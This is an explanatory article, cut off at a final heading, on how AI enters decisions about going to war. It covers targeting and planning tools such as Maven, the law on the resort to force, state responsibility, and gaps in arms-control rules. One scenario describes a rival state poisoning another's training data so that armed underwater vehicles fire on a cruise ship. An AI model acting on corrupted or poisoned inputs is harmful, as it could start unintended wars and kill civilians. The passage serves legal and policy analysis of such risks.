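# AI in decisions about war: gaps in regulation, the danger to human survival, and proposed remedies

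## How AI enters decisions about war

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human perception, learning or reasoning. Armed forces have used some form of it for decades, mostly in battlefield and supply operations, where it sorted drone footage, scheduled transport and guided weapons. In 2025 and 2026 its use spread further into headquarters, where programs now draft and compare plans for officers. Governments may come to use similar programs when they decide whether to go to war.

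### Three levels of decision

Deciding to engage a target means choosing one thing to hit, such as a radar or a truck, and when to hit it. An *autonomous weapon system* selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. Most of the public argument about military AI has been about these weapons.

To plan a campaign, staff officers work out which operations to mount, in what order and with which forces. They usually prepare several alternative plans, known as *courses of action*, and a commander chooses among them. The resort to force is a political decision. A president, cabinet or parliament decides whether the state goes to war, joins a war, or responds to an attack with force.

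These levels overlap. A planning cell that adds a neighbouring country's ports to its target list has made a staff decision as consequential as a political one. *Escalation*, a move to a more violent or more dangerous level of conflict, can therefore start well below cabinet level. A *strategy-selecting system* is an AI system that proposes, ranks or carries out courses of action for a campaign, a crisis or a war, rather than for a single target.

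### Two routes to the resort to force

Most scholars and officials have concentrated on AI in the conduct of war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) examine how existing AI could influence the decision to start one, and they describe two ways it could do so.

Under *automated self-defence*, a state authorises a system in advance to respond to an apparent attack without a further human decision. Erskine and Miller's examples are encounters between uncrewed aircraft or submarines that lead to unintended escalation, and automatic responses to a cyber attack. Suppose two navies each let their underwater vehicles return fire. If one vehicle's software classifies a sharp turn by the other as an attack and launches a torpedo, the two states may be in an armed conflict before any minister knows about it. Humans made their decision months earlier, when they wrote the conditions for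 firing.

A *decision-support system* gives human decision-makers assessments, predictions or recommendations but does not act itself. It might estimate the chance that a rival will invade within a month, or forecast how the rival would respond to sanctions and to an air strike. The leader still makes the choice, so there is a *human in the loop*, meaning that no action follows until a human has decided on it. Erskine and Miller cite press reports of early tools of this kind, including one that contractors built with US special forces to predict Taliban attacks. Intelligence agencies also already use AI to collect and sift the material that leaders read, which gives it an indirect role in their decisions.

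Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that the proposal is still speculative. They reason from the spread of AI in courts, medicine and aviation, from states' fear of falling behind their rivals, and from the new readiness of AI companies to sell to defence ministries. These grounds make such use likely but not inevitable, since leaders may be less willing to hand over this decision than hospitals are to hand over a diagnosis. Nuclear weapons are one example, since Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to let a machine decide whether to use them.

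### How a system arrives at a recommendation

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the United States plans strikes, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, a plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders. AI can speed up or take over parts of this human process, and a system that selects strategies would go through much the same steps.

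The process begins with data and a threat assessment. Software gathers reports, images and intercepted signals, identifies what they show, and estimates what the adversary is doing and may do next. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its main targeting platform, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A mistake at this stage carries into all the later ones. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports Central Command's preliminary finding that US intelligence maps still did not show that the building had been converted from military to civilian use. It remains unclear whether AI played any part in the strike, and officials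 blamed human error, but outdated data like this would mislead software as well as people.

Next the system generates courses of action. It may fill in templates that planners wrote, combine permitted moves, or compose plans in ordinary language. It can recommend only what it has generated, so a system with no diplomatic moves will not propose talks.

Then it scores each option against an objective, sometimes after running the option through a simulation. The standard form of the calculation is an expected value:

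S(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

Here *a* is a course of action, *o* an outcome, p(o | a) the probability of that outcome if the leader chooses *a*, and v(o) the value that the designers or users put on it. In an invented crisis, disabling the adversary's missiles is worth 100, a wider war is worth −200 and no change is worth 0. An air strike has a 70 per cent chance of disabling the missiles and a 30 per cent chance of causing a wider war, so it scores 70 − 60 = 10. A blockade has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of causing a wider war, so it scores 40 − 10 = 30 and is the recommended action. If the designers or users value a wider war at −50 instead, the strike scores 55 and the blockade 37.5, so the recommendation changes to the strike even though the facts about the adversary are the same.

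The system then ranks the options by score and presents them to a human. The display matters because a commander who sees three options with a percentage beside each does not see the options that ranked too low to be shown, or the value that somebody assigned to a wider war in the scoring.

### Language models and other planners

Planners differ in where the options and the scores come from. A planner built on *search* needs a formal model of the situation that specifies the possible positions, the moves open to each side, the result of each move and a scoring rule. The program looks ahead through sequences of moves and replies and returns the sequence with the best score, as a chess program does. In *reinforcement learning*, a program plays through a simulation many times, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. In both cases an auditor can read the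 objective, because somebody has written it down, but the behaviour that reinforcement learning produces can be very hard to inspect. Both kinds of planner also depend on an accurate model of the world, and no one can reliably simulate how a foreign cabinet will act under threat.

Developers train a *large language model*, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. It can write options for a crisis without anyone listing the permitted moves beforehand, and it can use both diplomatic cables and tables of fuel stocks. But it may rank those options, or give one a 60 per cent chance of success, without having calculated anything. Its objective depends partly on the user's wording and partly on its training, and no one can extract the part that comes from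 training as a formula.

Erskine and Miller say that language models predict the next symbol in a series and are not built to seek the truth. This describes the first stage of training well but understates what the later stages add, when developers reward correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming that a machine can check. In strategy, nobody can check in the same way whether a blockade would have averted a war. Designers can also combine language models with simulations, so that the model drafts the options and the simulation scores them.

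### What armed forces use in 2025 and 2026

Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* recounts that the US military was already using planning software in the 1990s, when it fielded the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to optimise the movement of people and supplies. The main American platform today is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines intelligence on a single map, marks possible targets, and proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike them. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers from Palantir's own claim about growth that it had about 80,000 a year later.

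Officials have confirmed that AI had a role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, announced in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He named no system, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted. By Klare's account, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference the next day that Maven identified the unit best placed to hit a target and generated courses of action for it. Those courses of action covered directions of attack and munitions, which is far narrower than a plan for a campaign. In *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, Cooper (2026) reported over 13,500 strikes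 in 38 days. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that pace came from software and how much from the number of aircraft and missiles available.

The part that Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, played in Maven is less certain. The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to prioritize targets (republished by The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*). Klare likewise writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One disagrees, describing Claude as an add-on that ties other modules together and does not itself recommend targets. This difference may matter little to an officer who asks Claude for a ranked list and gets one, whichever module did the ranking. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in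 a dispute over terms of use and turned to other suppliers.

The Pentagon now wants to use AI in campaign planning. In an AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, ordered seven projects. "Agent Network" is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. "Ender's Foundry" is to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and "Project Grant" is to change how the country practises deterrence, which the strategy explains in one vague sentence. The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, lists operational planning among its intended uses. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled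 Battle Management and Targeting*, says that the network will give commanders options within seconds and that it does not autonomously select or strike targets. The announcement shows what the department intends but provides very little evidence of how well the network works.

Figures on performance come mostly from vendors or small trials. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is an advertisement, and the 36 per cent is the company's own figure for its work with two US commands. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute with a viability rating of 97 per cent, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. The trial lasted two weeks, the vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand, and experienced planners still had to finish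 the work. Viability meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, so a viable plan could still be a bad one.

The Pentagon's AI projects receive little outside scrutiny. Congress's auditors surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts are pressing it to publish as much as it did under its old name (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

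For China, the best public evidence is a record of what its army has asked for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of procurement requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for decision-support systems that would use open-source data for strategic decisions as well as for targeting. These requests are evidence of demand, but they don't show whether anyone delivered a working system. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the researchers believe Chinese leaders distrust their own chain of command and want to make up for their officers' lack of combat experience. The same article reports that Chinese officers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model an enemy. The longer-term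 goal is an AI "command brain", but NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that poor data, unreliable systems, a shortage of talent and political risk stand in the way.

The evidence of AI use is strongest for targeting. For campaign planning, there are official projects and early trials. For decisions about whether to use force, there are procurement requests, press reports of prediction tools, and a reasoned expectation that AI will be used.

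### The law, and two disputes

The *law on the resort to force* (jus ad bellum) determines when a state may use force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. *International humanitarian law* (jus in bello) governs how the parties fight once a war has begun. For instance, it requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants.

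Critics who say this law has a gap can mean different things. In a *gap of scope*, no rule covers the system. In a *gap of application*, a rule covers the system, but nobody can apply it to the way the system works, as when a government claims self-defence based on a prediction that no one can reconstruct. In a *gap of enforcement*, a rule applies, but nobody can detect or punish a breach.

The first of two disputes is whether the law covers AI systems that select strategies. Some argue that it clearly does, because the UN Charter binds states whatever advice they take, so an unlawful invasion remains unlawful even if an AI system recommended it. Others answer that rules written with human deliberation in mind leave gaps. Erskine and Miller add that negotiators have rarely discussed AI in decisions to go to war.

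The other dispute is about whether AI systems themselves would tend towards war. Some writers expect that AI built to seek advantage would, because it will find and exploit openings for attack. Others expect AI that is good at strategy to look for a settlement that each side prefers to fighting, because war harms both.

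## The case that existing law already binds AI-assisted decisions

The argument that the UN Charter binds states whatever advice they take has a precedent in the law on nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that the Charter's rules "apply to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, cites that passage and a General Assembly resolution of December 2024, which affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. He has no doubt that the rules on the resort to force cover military AI.

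Some governments go further and say that new rules are unnecessary or even harmful. Their case has some force, because a treaty that listed forbidden systems would soon be out of date, and governments could claim that it permitted whatever it left out. A general prohibition on attacking other states avoids both problems.

Russia makes this argument most bluntly, writing in its 2025 submission to the UN that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions or for adapting the law. A Russian Federation position paper (2026) adds that the law's requirements apply to humans rather than machines, and that talk of prohibitions is premature while states cannot agree on what "AI" means. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual likewise states that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, not on weapons.

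It is harder to say how many other states agree. China, France, India, Israel and the United Kingdom are among the contributors to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), which Russia reads as showing that the overwhelming majority of states accept that existing law applies. But a state can accept this and still want additional law. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, lists Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that have not backed a pre-emptive ban, but this does not show that they consider current law sufficient.

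Russia also weakened its own claim that existing rules are sufficient when it broke them by invading Ukraine in 2022. The invasion is stronger evidence that the rules are poorly enforced than that they have gaps, since the 141 states that condemned it in the General Assembly could identify the rule it broke, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

### Force and self-defence

A government that wants to use force without the Security Council's authorisation, or the consent of the state on whose territory it acts, must justify it as self-defence under Article 51. It must first point to an armed attack. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ reserved that term for force of serious scale and effects, although the United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. On the Court's reading, a state does not gain the right to strike back just because software labels a border skirmish or a minor hack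 "hostile".

If the attack has not yet begun, the state must at least show that it is *imminent*. The classic test comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who was protesting Britain's destruction of the American steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. He required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter ever allows a state to strike before an attack. Some who think it does would let a state act in the last feasible window before a grave attack. Roscini is much stricter and would require that the attack be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything else.

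The mere possibility of an attack gives a state no right to use force. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* recounts that Israel defended its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as anticipatory self-defence, and that the Security Council unanimously condemned it. In ZMINA's *Without international law, civilians pay enormous price*, UN legal expert Ben Saul applies the same rule to the American and Israeli attack on Iran, saying that preventing a country from getting nuclear weapons is not a lawful reason for force unless that country has attacked first. So even a perfectly accurate AI forecast of a rival's conduct a year ahead would not give a government a legal ground for war.

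*Necessity* means that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. According to Roscini, the state need not have tried negotiation, sanctions or passive cyber defences, but it must have had good reason to expect they would fail. A government acting on an AI recommendation therefore needs evidence that somebody considered those alternatives, and a planning system unable to generate diplomatic options cannot provide that evidence. The right of self-defence also lapses while the Security Council is taking measures that effectively restore peace.

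*Proportionality* limits how much force the state may use. The ICJ has sometimes compared the response with the attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it found that the United States had used too much force when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft after a mine damaged one American warship without killing anyone. Most scholars, including Roscini, instead measure the response against its purpose, which is to halt and repel the attack. The campaign's length, geographical reach, targets and damage are evidence of whether the state kept to that purpose. In 2005, the Court held that Uganda had not done so when it responded to cross-border raids by seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

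If the people who write a strategy-selecting system's objective have it score plans by how much they weaken the adversary, the plan it ranks highest may well go beyond stopping the attack, and a government that carried out such a plan would break the law. Necessity and proportionality also apply for as long as the fighting lasts, so a plan that was lawful on the first day may be unlawful on the tenth.

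AI might even help states comply with existing law. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, suggest that an algorithm could find alternatives to force, or show that hitting one command centre would stop an attack more effectively than hitting a missile site. They doubt that senior officials today weigh the risk of a needless strike against the risk of waiting as carefully as health services weigh false positives against false negatives.

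### The state answers for its software

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their instructions. The articles seem to need no special clause for machines, since a torpedo launch is still the navy's act when software carries it out. Deeks and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for its algorithms as it is for its human agents, because otherwise any government could escape its obligations by automating its decisions.

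The articles excuse a breach caused by *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes compliance materially impossible. But a state cannot plead it if its own conduct helped cause the event or it assumed the risk. A government that deploys a system it knows to be unpredictable has arguably assumed the risk.

The law is much less settled on what happens when the system is simply wrong. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which read literally leaves no room for mistakes, but state practice suggests there is some. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the aircraft for an attacker. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake of fact, and several states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, seemed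 to agree. Marko Milanovic, the scholar who has studied the question most closely, tentatively accepts an excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes, but only in on-the-spot reactions that meet Webster's formula.

### Three ways to start a war by error

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, opened *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018) with an imagined patrol on the Estonian border, where a soldier trips, his rifle goes off, and a Russian robot registers the shots. She has since developed three scenarios about armed underwater vehicles that defend a country without a human decision.

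In the first, the system is flawed. State A has put its vehicles through the military's normal tests, but they misread two of State B's warships, which are passing lawfully through A's territorial sea, as an imminent threat and sink them. If the Charter leaves no room for error, A has plainly broken the law. If it allows for reasonable mistakes, A may escape responsibility if it can prove that it built and tested the vehicles carefully, though it might still owe compensation. Deeks would expect a reasonable state to withdraw the vehicles at once and test them again.

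In the second scenario, State B corrupts the data on which A trains its vehicles. The vehicles misidentify a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers aboard, as a warship about to attack, and fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in C. If the corruption came before A's legal review and testing, A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing would have prevented or revealed it. If B hacked the vehicles afterwards, A can argue that it took reasonable care, or plead force majeure, though others would reply that anyone who deploys such systems should foresee hacking. B's sabotage is probably not a use of force in itself, but the case against B is stronger if it could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles at somebody.

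In the third, State A's vehicles approach State B's and switch on active sonar to learn more about them. State B's vehicles respond by jamming the sonar. State A's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. State B's vehicles are built to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink State A's. Neither state programmed an attack, and each step may look defensible on its own. Deeks rejects force majeure because, although such an encounter might have been a freak event in 2015, so many states now use these vehicles that both should have foreseen it. She concludes that both acted unreasonably.

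She draws from this a standard of care of good faith and objective reasonableness. To meet it, a state should train its system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and put it through a thorough legal review. She adds more controversial checks: very high confidence levels before deployment, friendly hackers who try to break into the system, and trials against an adversarial system. If governments think reasonableness does not demand this much, she would have them adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution". She believes these checks would very likely have prevented the accidents in all three scenarios. She would apply the same standard of care to a decision-support system that led a government to use force.

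Her analysis shows that a lawyer can address much of the problem with existing concepts. But the extra checks are her own proposal, and she calls her conclusions preliminary because there is so little state practice. The *Vincennes* precedent concerned a crew with minutes to decide, and states might not be as lenient toward engineers who had years to make their decisions.

### Precautions and weapons reviews

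Once fighting starts, international humanitarian law applies to each attack, whichever side is in the right. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Much of this is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States. The standard in court rulings and military manuals is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

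A commander who receives a target list from an AI system therefore still has to verify it. In the strike on the school in Minab, the legal question about the outdated maps is whether someone could feasibly have checked them against newer information. The answer would not depend on whether a clerk or a program had kept the old entry.

Mark Klamberg of Stockholm University is more optimistic than most about building such duties into the software. According to the summary of his work in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks programmers could reduce distinction and proportionality to formulas, with people continuously checking the results. This seems plausible for telling a tank from a bus, but much less so for deciding how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a bridge, a question on which experienced officers disagree.

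When a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of the Protocol requires a *weapons review* to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers need to know how often it correctly recognises a lawful target, but no rule sets a minimum rate. One former adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a very high level of confidence, because the commander must judge the lawfulness of an attack earlier than with an ordinary weapon.

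The Russian position paper points out that Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review or oblige a state to share the results. It counts both as advantages because they leave room for national circumstances. They also mean that an outsider cannot tell what error rate a ministry accepted, or whether it held a serious review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice even counts as a "means or method of warfare".

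### Commanders and leaders

Individuals can be criminally liable as well as states. The most direct route is to charge the person who gave the order. Russia's 2025 submission places responsibility for using an AI-enabled weapon on the official who assigns its mission and orders its use, and says this official should understand how it works. It also says developers and manufacturers are responsible for their decisions. *Warfare* argues that today's systems are tools, so the person who switched one on is a better candidate for blame than the machine. It concedes that this may be unfair when the machine does something nobody could predict.

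Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, superiors can be liable even if they gave no criminal order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A commander who learns that his officers approve every target a program suggests without checking, and lets them continue, could be liable for the war crimes that follow. But the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime. A program cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind, and if the officer using it made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander was himself at fault in deploying the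 system. Klamberg proposes that disciplinary bodies look first at supervisors and others with real control over a system rather than at its operators.

The decision to start a war falls under the crime of aggression. The Rome Statute limits this crime to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, and to uses of force that manifestly violate the UN Charter by their character, gravity and scale. Relying on an AI recommendation is no defence in itself, but a prime minister may have a defence if he honestly believed facts that would have made the attack lawful, since the crime requires awareness of the circumstances that made it unlawful. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over aggression by nationals of states outside the treaty unless the Security Council refers the case. China, Israel, Russia and the United States are outside the treaty,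 and all but Israel can veto a referral.

### War powers: the American example

US law also constrains the president's decisions about war, and his duties under it are the same whether people or an AI system advised him. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, explaining why this was necessary, his legal authority for doing it, and the operation's expected scope and duration. Unless Congress authorises the operation, he must end it within 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal requires it.

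Presidents of both parties have ordered strikes without asking Congress first. Justice Department lawyers have defended this when an important national interest was at stake and the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting fell short of "war" in the constitutional sense. If a decision-support system estimates that a strike carries little risk of retaliation, that estimate could become evidence that the president needs no vote, and members of Congress may have no means of checking it. With automated self-defence, the exchange could end almost as soon as the 48 hours begin. Deeks and colleagues worry that opaque algorithms will weaken parliaments that have a constitutional role in decisions on war, as well as citizens who might oppose a conflict.

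### A first strike on a 90 per cent warning

An invented case shows how these rules work together. State B is massing aircraft near its border with State A. A's decision-support system reports with 90 per cent confidence that an attack is imminent. A's cabinet orders the air force to bomb B's airfields, and dozens of people die. B turns out to have been holding an exercise.

A court would first need to know what the 90 per cent meant. If it is a reliable probability, nine out of ten such warnings precede a real attack, and a state that always struck on such a warning would attack an innocent neighbour one time in ten. The figure may also mean something much weaker, for instance that the system catches 90 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of crises that end peacefully. If one crisis in 50 leads to an attack, then in 1,000 crises the system would catch 18 of the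 20 attacks and raise 98 false alarms in the 980 crises that end peacefully. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, about 16 per cent, would be correct.

A's engineers would struggle to prove which kind of figure they had. Deeks and colleagues note that states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and that these differ so much that past cases may be a poor guide. They use almost exactly this example, a machine that reports only a 90 per cent chance of attack, to show how leaders might act on a number without understanding where it came from. A better system would list its grounds, such as satellite images of troop movements and B's past behaviour in similar crises. Ministers could then notice what it had missed, perhaps that B holds an exercise every autumn.

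Whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse A depends on the test applied. The literal reading of Article 51 would not excuse it, because no armed attack occurred or was about to. Milanovic's narrower version of the excuse would require A to show that it was reacting on the spot with no time to deliberate, which is difficult when its cabinet met, debated and approved a list of airfields. A has a real chance only under the broader test of reasonableness, and on Deeks's account A would bear the burden of proof. It would have to produce its test results and known error rates, show that it had protected the system against tampering, and explain what ministers knew about the system's limits and what other intelligence they consulted.

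Even then, A would have excused only its belief that B was about to attack. It would also have to explain why it bombed the airfields instead of telephoning B's government or putting its own air defences on alert. The RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) argues similarly that when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing all 176 people aboard, its mistake about what the aircraft was did not by itself make destroying it necessary or proportionate. A would probably lose on these facts, because a confident forecast of an attack does not show that the alternatives would have failed.

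A would owe B reparation, though B could take A to the ICJ only if both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. A's ministers would probably escape conviction for aggression if they sincerely believed the warning. The pilots and their commanders bombed military airfields, which is not a war crime merely because the war was unlawful. A developer who hid bad test results might face charges or a lawsuit under A's law. Quite possibly, the state would pay and nobody would go to prison. The same thing happens after human errors. The United States, for example, paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed by the *Vincennes*, without admitting legal liability.

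B, meanwhile, has lost airmen and must decide whether to retaliate. Deeks argues in her poisoned-system scenario that a victim who believes the attack was an accident should conclude that responding with force is unnecessary. The attacker would have to make contact immediately and perhaps open its warning system to inspection, though few armed forces would want to give a rival that access during a crisis.

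### Where its defenders admit strain

Roscini is certain that the law applies, but he thinks it would be very difficult to translate necessity and proportionality into code because they are abstract and depend heavily on context. Deeks and colleagues add that states disagree about what these terms mean, so each would train its system on the historical cases that suit its own reading. A government with a permissive view of self-defence would get permissive advice from its system, and that advice would look like a neutral calculation.

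They also concede that a state may be unable, as well as unwilling, to explain why it used force. Other governments will not accept "We went to war because the computer told us to." A state could stop trying to predict each step a system will take and require only that every step stay within legal limits, but it would then be unable to explain the system's actions. They therefore recommend limiting automatic responses to the least force that will stop an attack until a human can assess it.

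Human control over the final decision may not preserve much human judgement. Deeks and colleagues describe a cascade in which a small bias in one algorithm feeds into a second and then a third, until the leader chooses among options that the errors have already shaped. Their due diligence standard concerns the process more than the result. They accept that an algorithm, like a human, could err without making the state legally responsible. A state could then attack a country that had done nothing to provoke it without breaking any rule.

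Attribution is a further difficulty. Deeks and colleagues imagine an algorithm that runs on servers in one state and blows up power stations in another. The first state denies making the algorithm and refuses to switch it off. They leave open whether the second state may bomb the servers without knowing who attacked it.

Even Russia concedes in its position paper that a unified and clear understanding of how existing rules work in practice for military AI is a "necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations, and it wants talks to establish one. In the same paper, it rejects explainability and traceability as subjective, non-legal ideas that have no place in those talks. Yet a state that mistakenly struck first on a machine's warning would need those properties to prove that its mistake was reasonable.

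## The case that existing rules miss systems that select strategy

The UN Charter binds a government that goes to war on a machine's advice, but it has no rule about the machine. Erskine and Miller call this an international "regulatory blind spot". Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but have rarely put the use of AI in decisions to start a war on the agenda. They already recognise the danger that people on the battlefield will defer to a machine until their own judgement deteriorates. The same danger should arise when leaders decide whether to go to war, where a mistake could do much more harm.

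### Why negotiators look elsewhere

A drone that chooses its own victims is easy to picture and to campaign against. A program that drafts an assessment for ministers does not kill anyone directly, so officials do not think of it as part of the kill chain, even though its advice could start many kill chains. Erskine and Miller think this harmless appearance explains much of the neglect of such programs.

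The software also has ordinary civilian uses. One example is Llama, a language model that Meta lets people download. The contractor Scale AI adapted a version of it for the US military and advertised it for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. The adapted version is largely the same model that students use for essays, so a treaty on dangerous software would need a way to distinguish the two.

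Cabinets discuss war in secret, so outsiders seldom learn what tools they use. States are also very reluctant to accept limits on their power to decide on war. Limits on how a government takes advice before a war would involve foreigners in its private deliberations, which is more intrusive than a ban on a class of landmine. And no state wants to give up an advantage that its rivals might keep.

Erskine and Miller also suspect a failure of imagination, since negotiators tend to regulate what they have already seen. This is partly excusable, because a rule written now for chatbots might not suit the systems governments use in ten years. Secrecy and sovereignty look like more lasting obstacles. One bad incident could shift public attention, but it would not make cabinets more willing to disclose their files.

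### A test case

Suppose a prime minister's office licenses a commercial language model. A contractor adapts it, connects it to intelligence reports and installs it as a crisis adviser. A neighbouring state moves missiles towards the border, and the prime minister asks what to do. The system recommends bombing the missile sites before the neighbour can use them. It ranks this above raising the alert level or calling the neighbour's president, and gives three paragraphs of reasons. She agrees and orders the strike.

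The system never controlled a weapon, and a human made the decision. A rule covers this case if it would have required someone to take a precaution before the prime minister read the system's recommendation, for example by testing the system, restricting its use, recording its output or keeping it out of the decision.

### Rules about weapons

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and some landmines. According to the Belfer Center, the treaty's members began to study autonomous weapons in 2013, and their expert group endorsed guiding principles in 2019. These include the primacy of international humanitarian law, human supervision, and a warning against treating the machines as people.

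The group's working text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The adviser has no weapon and engages no targets, and the prime minister intervened decisively. Even a treaty with this definition would therefore not cover the adviser. The group is due to report to a conference in Geneva in November 2026.

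The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds only the US armed forces. The January 2023 version applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets an operator has chosen. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. An AI system that advises on strategy is not a weapon system, so the directive would not apply to it.

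That version may not last. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language copy of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in early September. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and would update the definitions instead of replacing them. Either approach would still define weapons rather than systems that select strategy.

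The memorandum itself applies more widely. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes a framework for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies, so it would cover an AI adviser that one of them ran for the president. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and bars agencies from using them for censorship or unlawful surveillance. But its main purpose is to speed up adoption, and the qualities it requires are so general that a system could have them all and still give terrible advice about a war.

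Extending the directive's test of human judgement to advisory systems might not help much either. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by an army officer and two academics published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a hypothetical system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commander has minutes to choose and no time to verify the report. When he picks an option, a human has formally exercised judgement, although the machine supplied both the facts and the choices.

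### Two European laws with military exclusions

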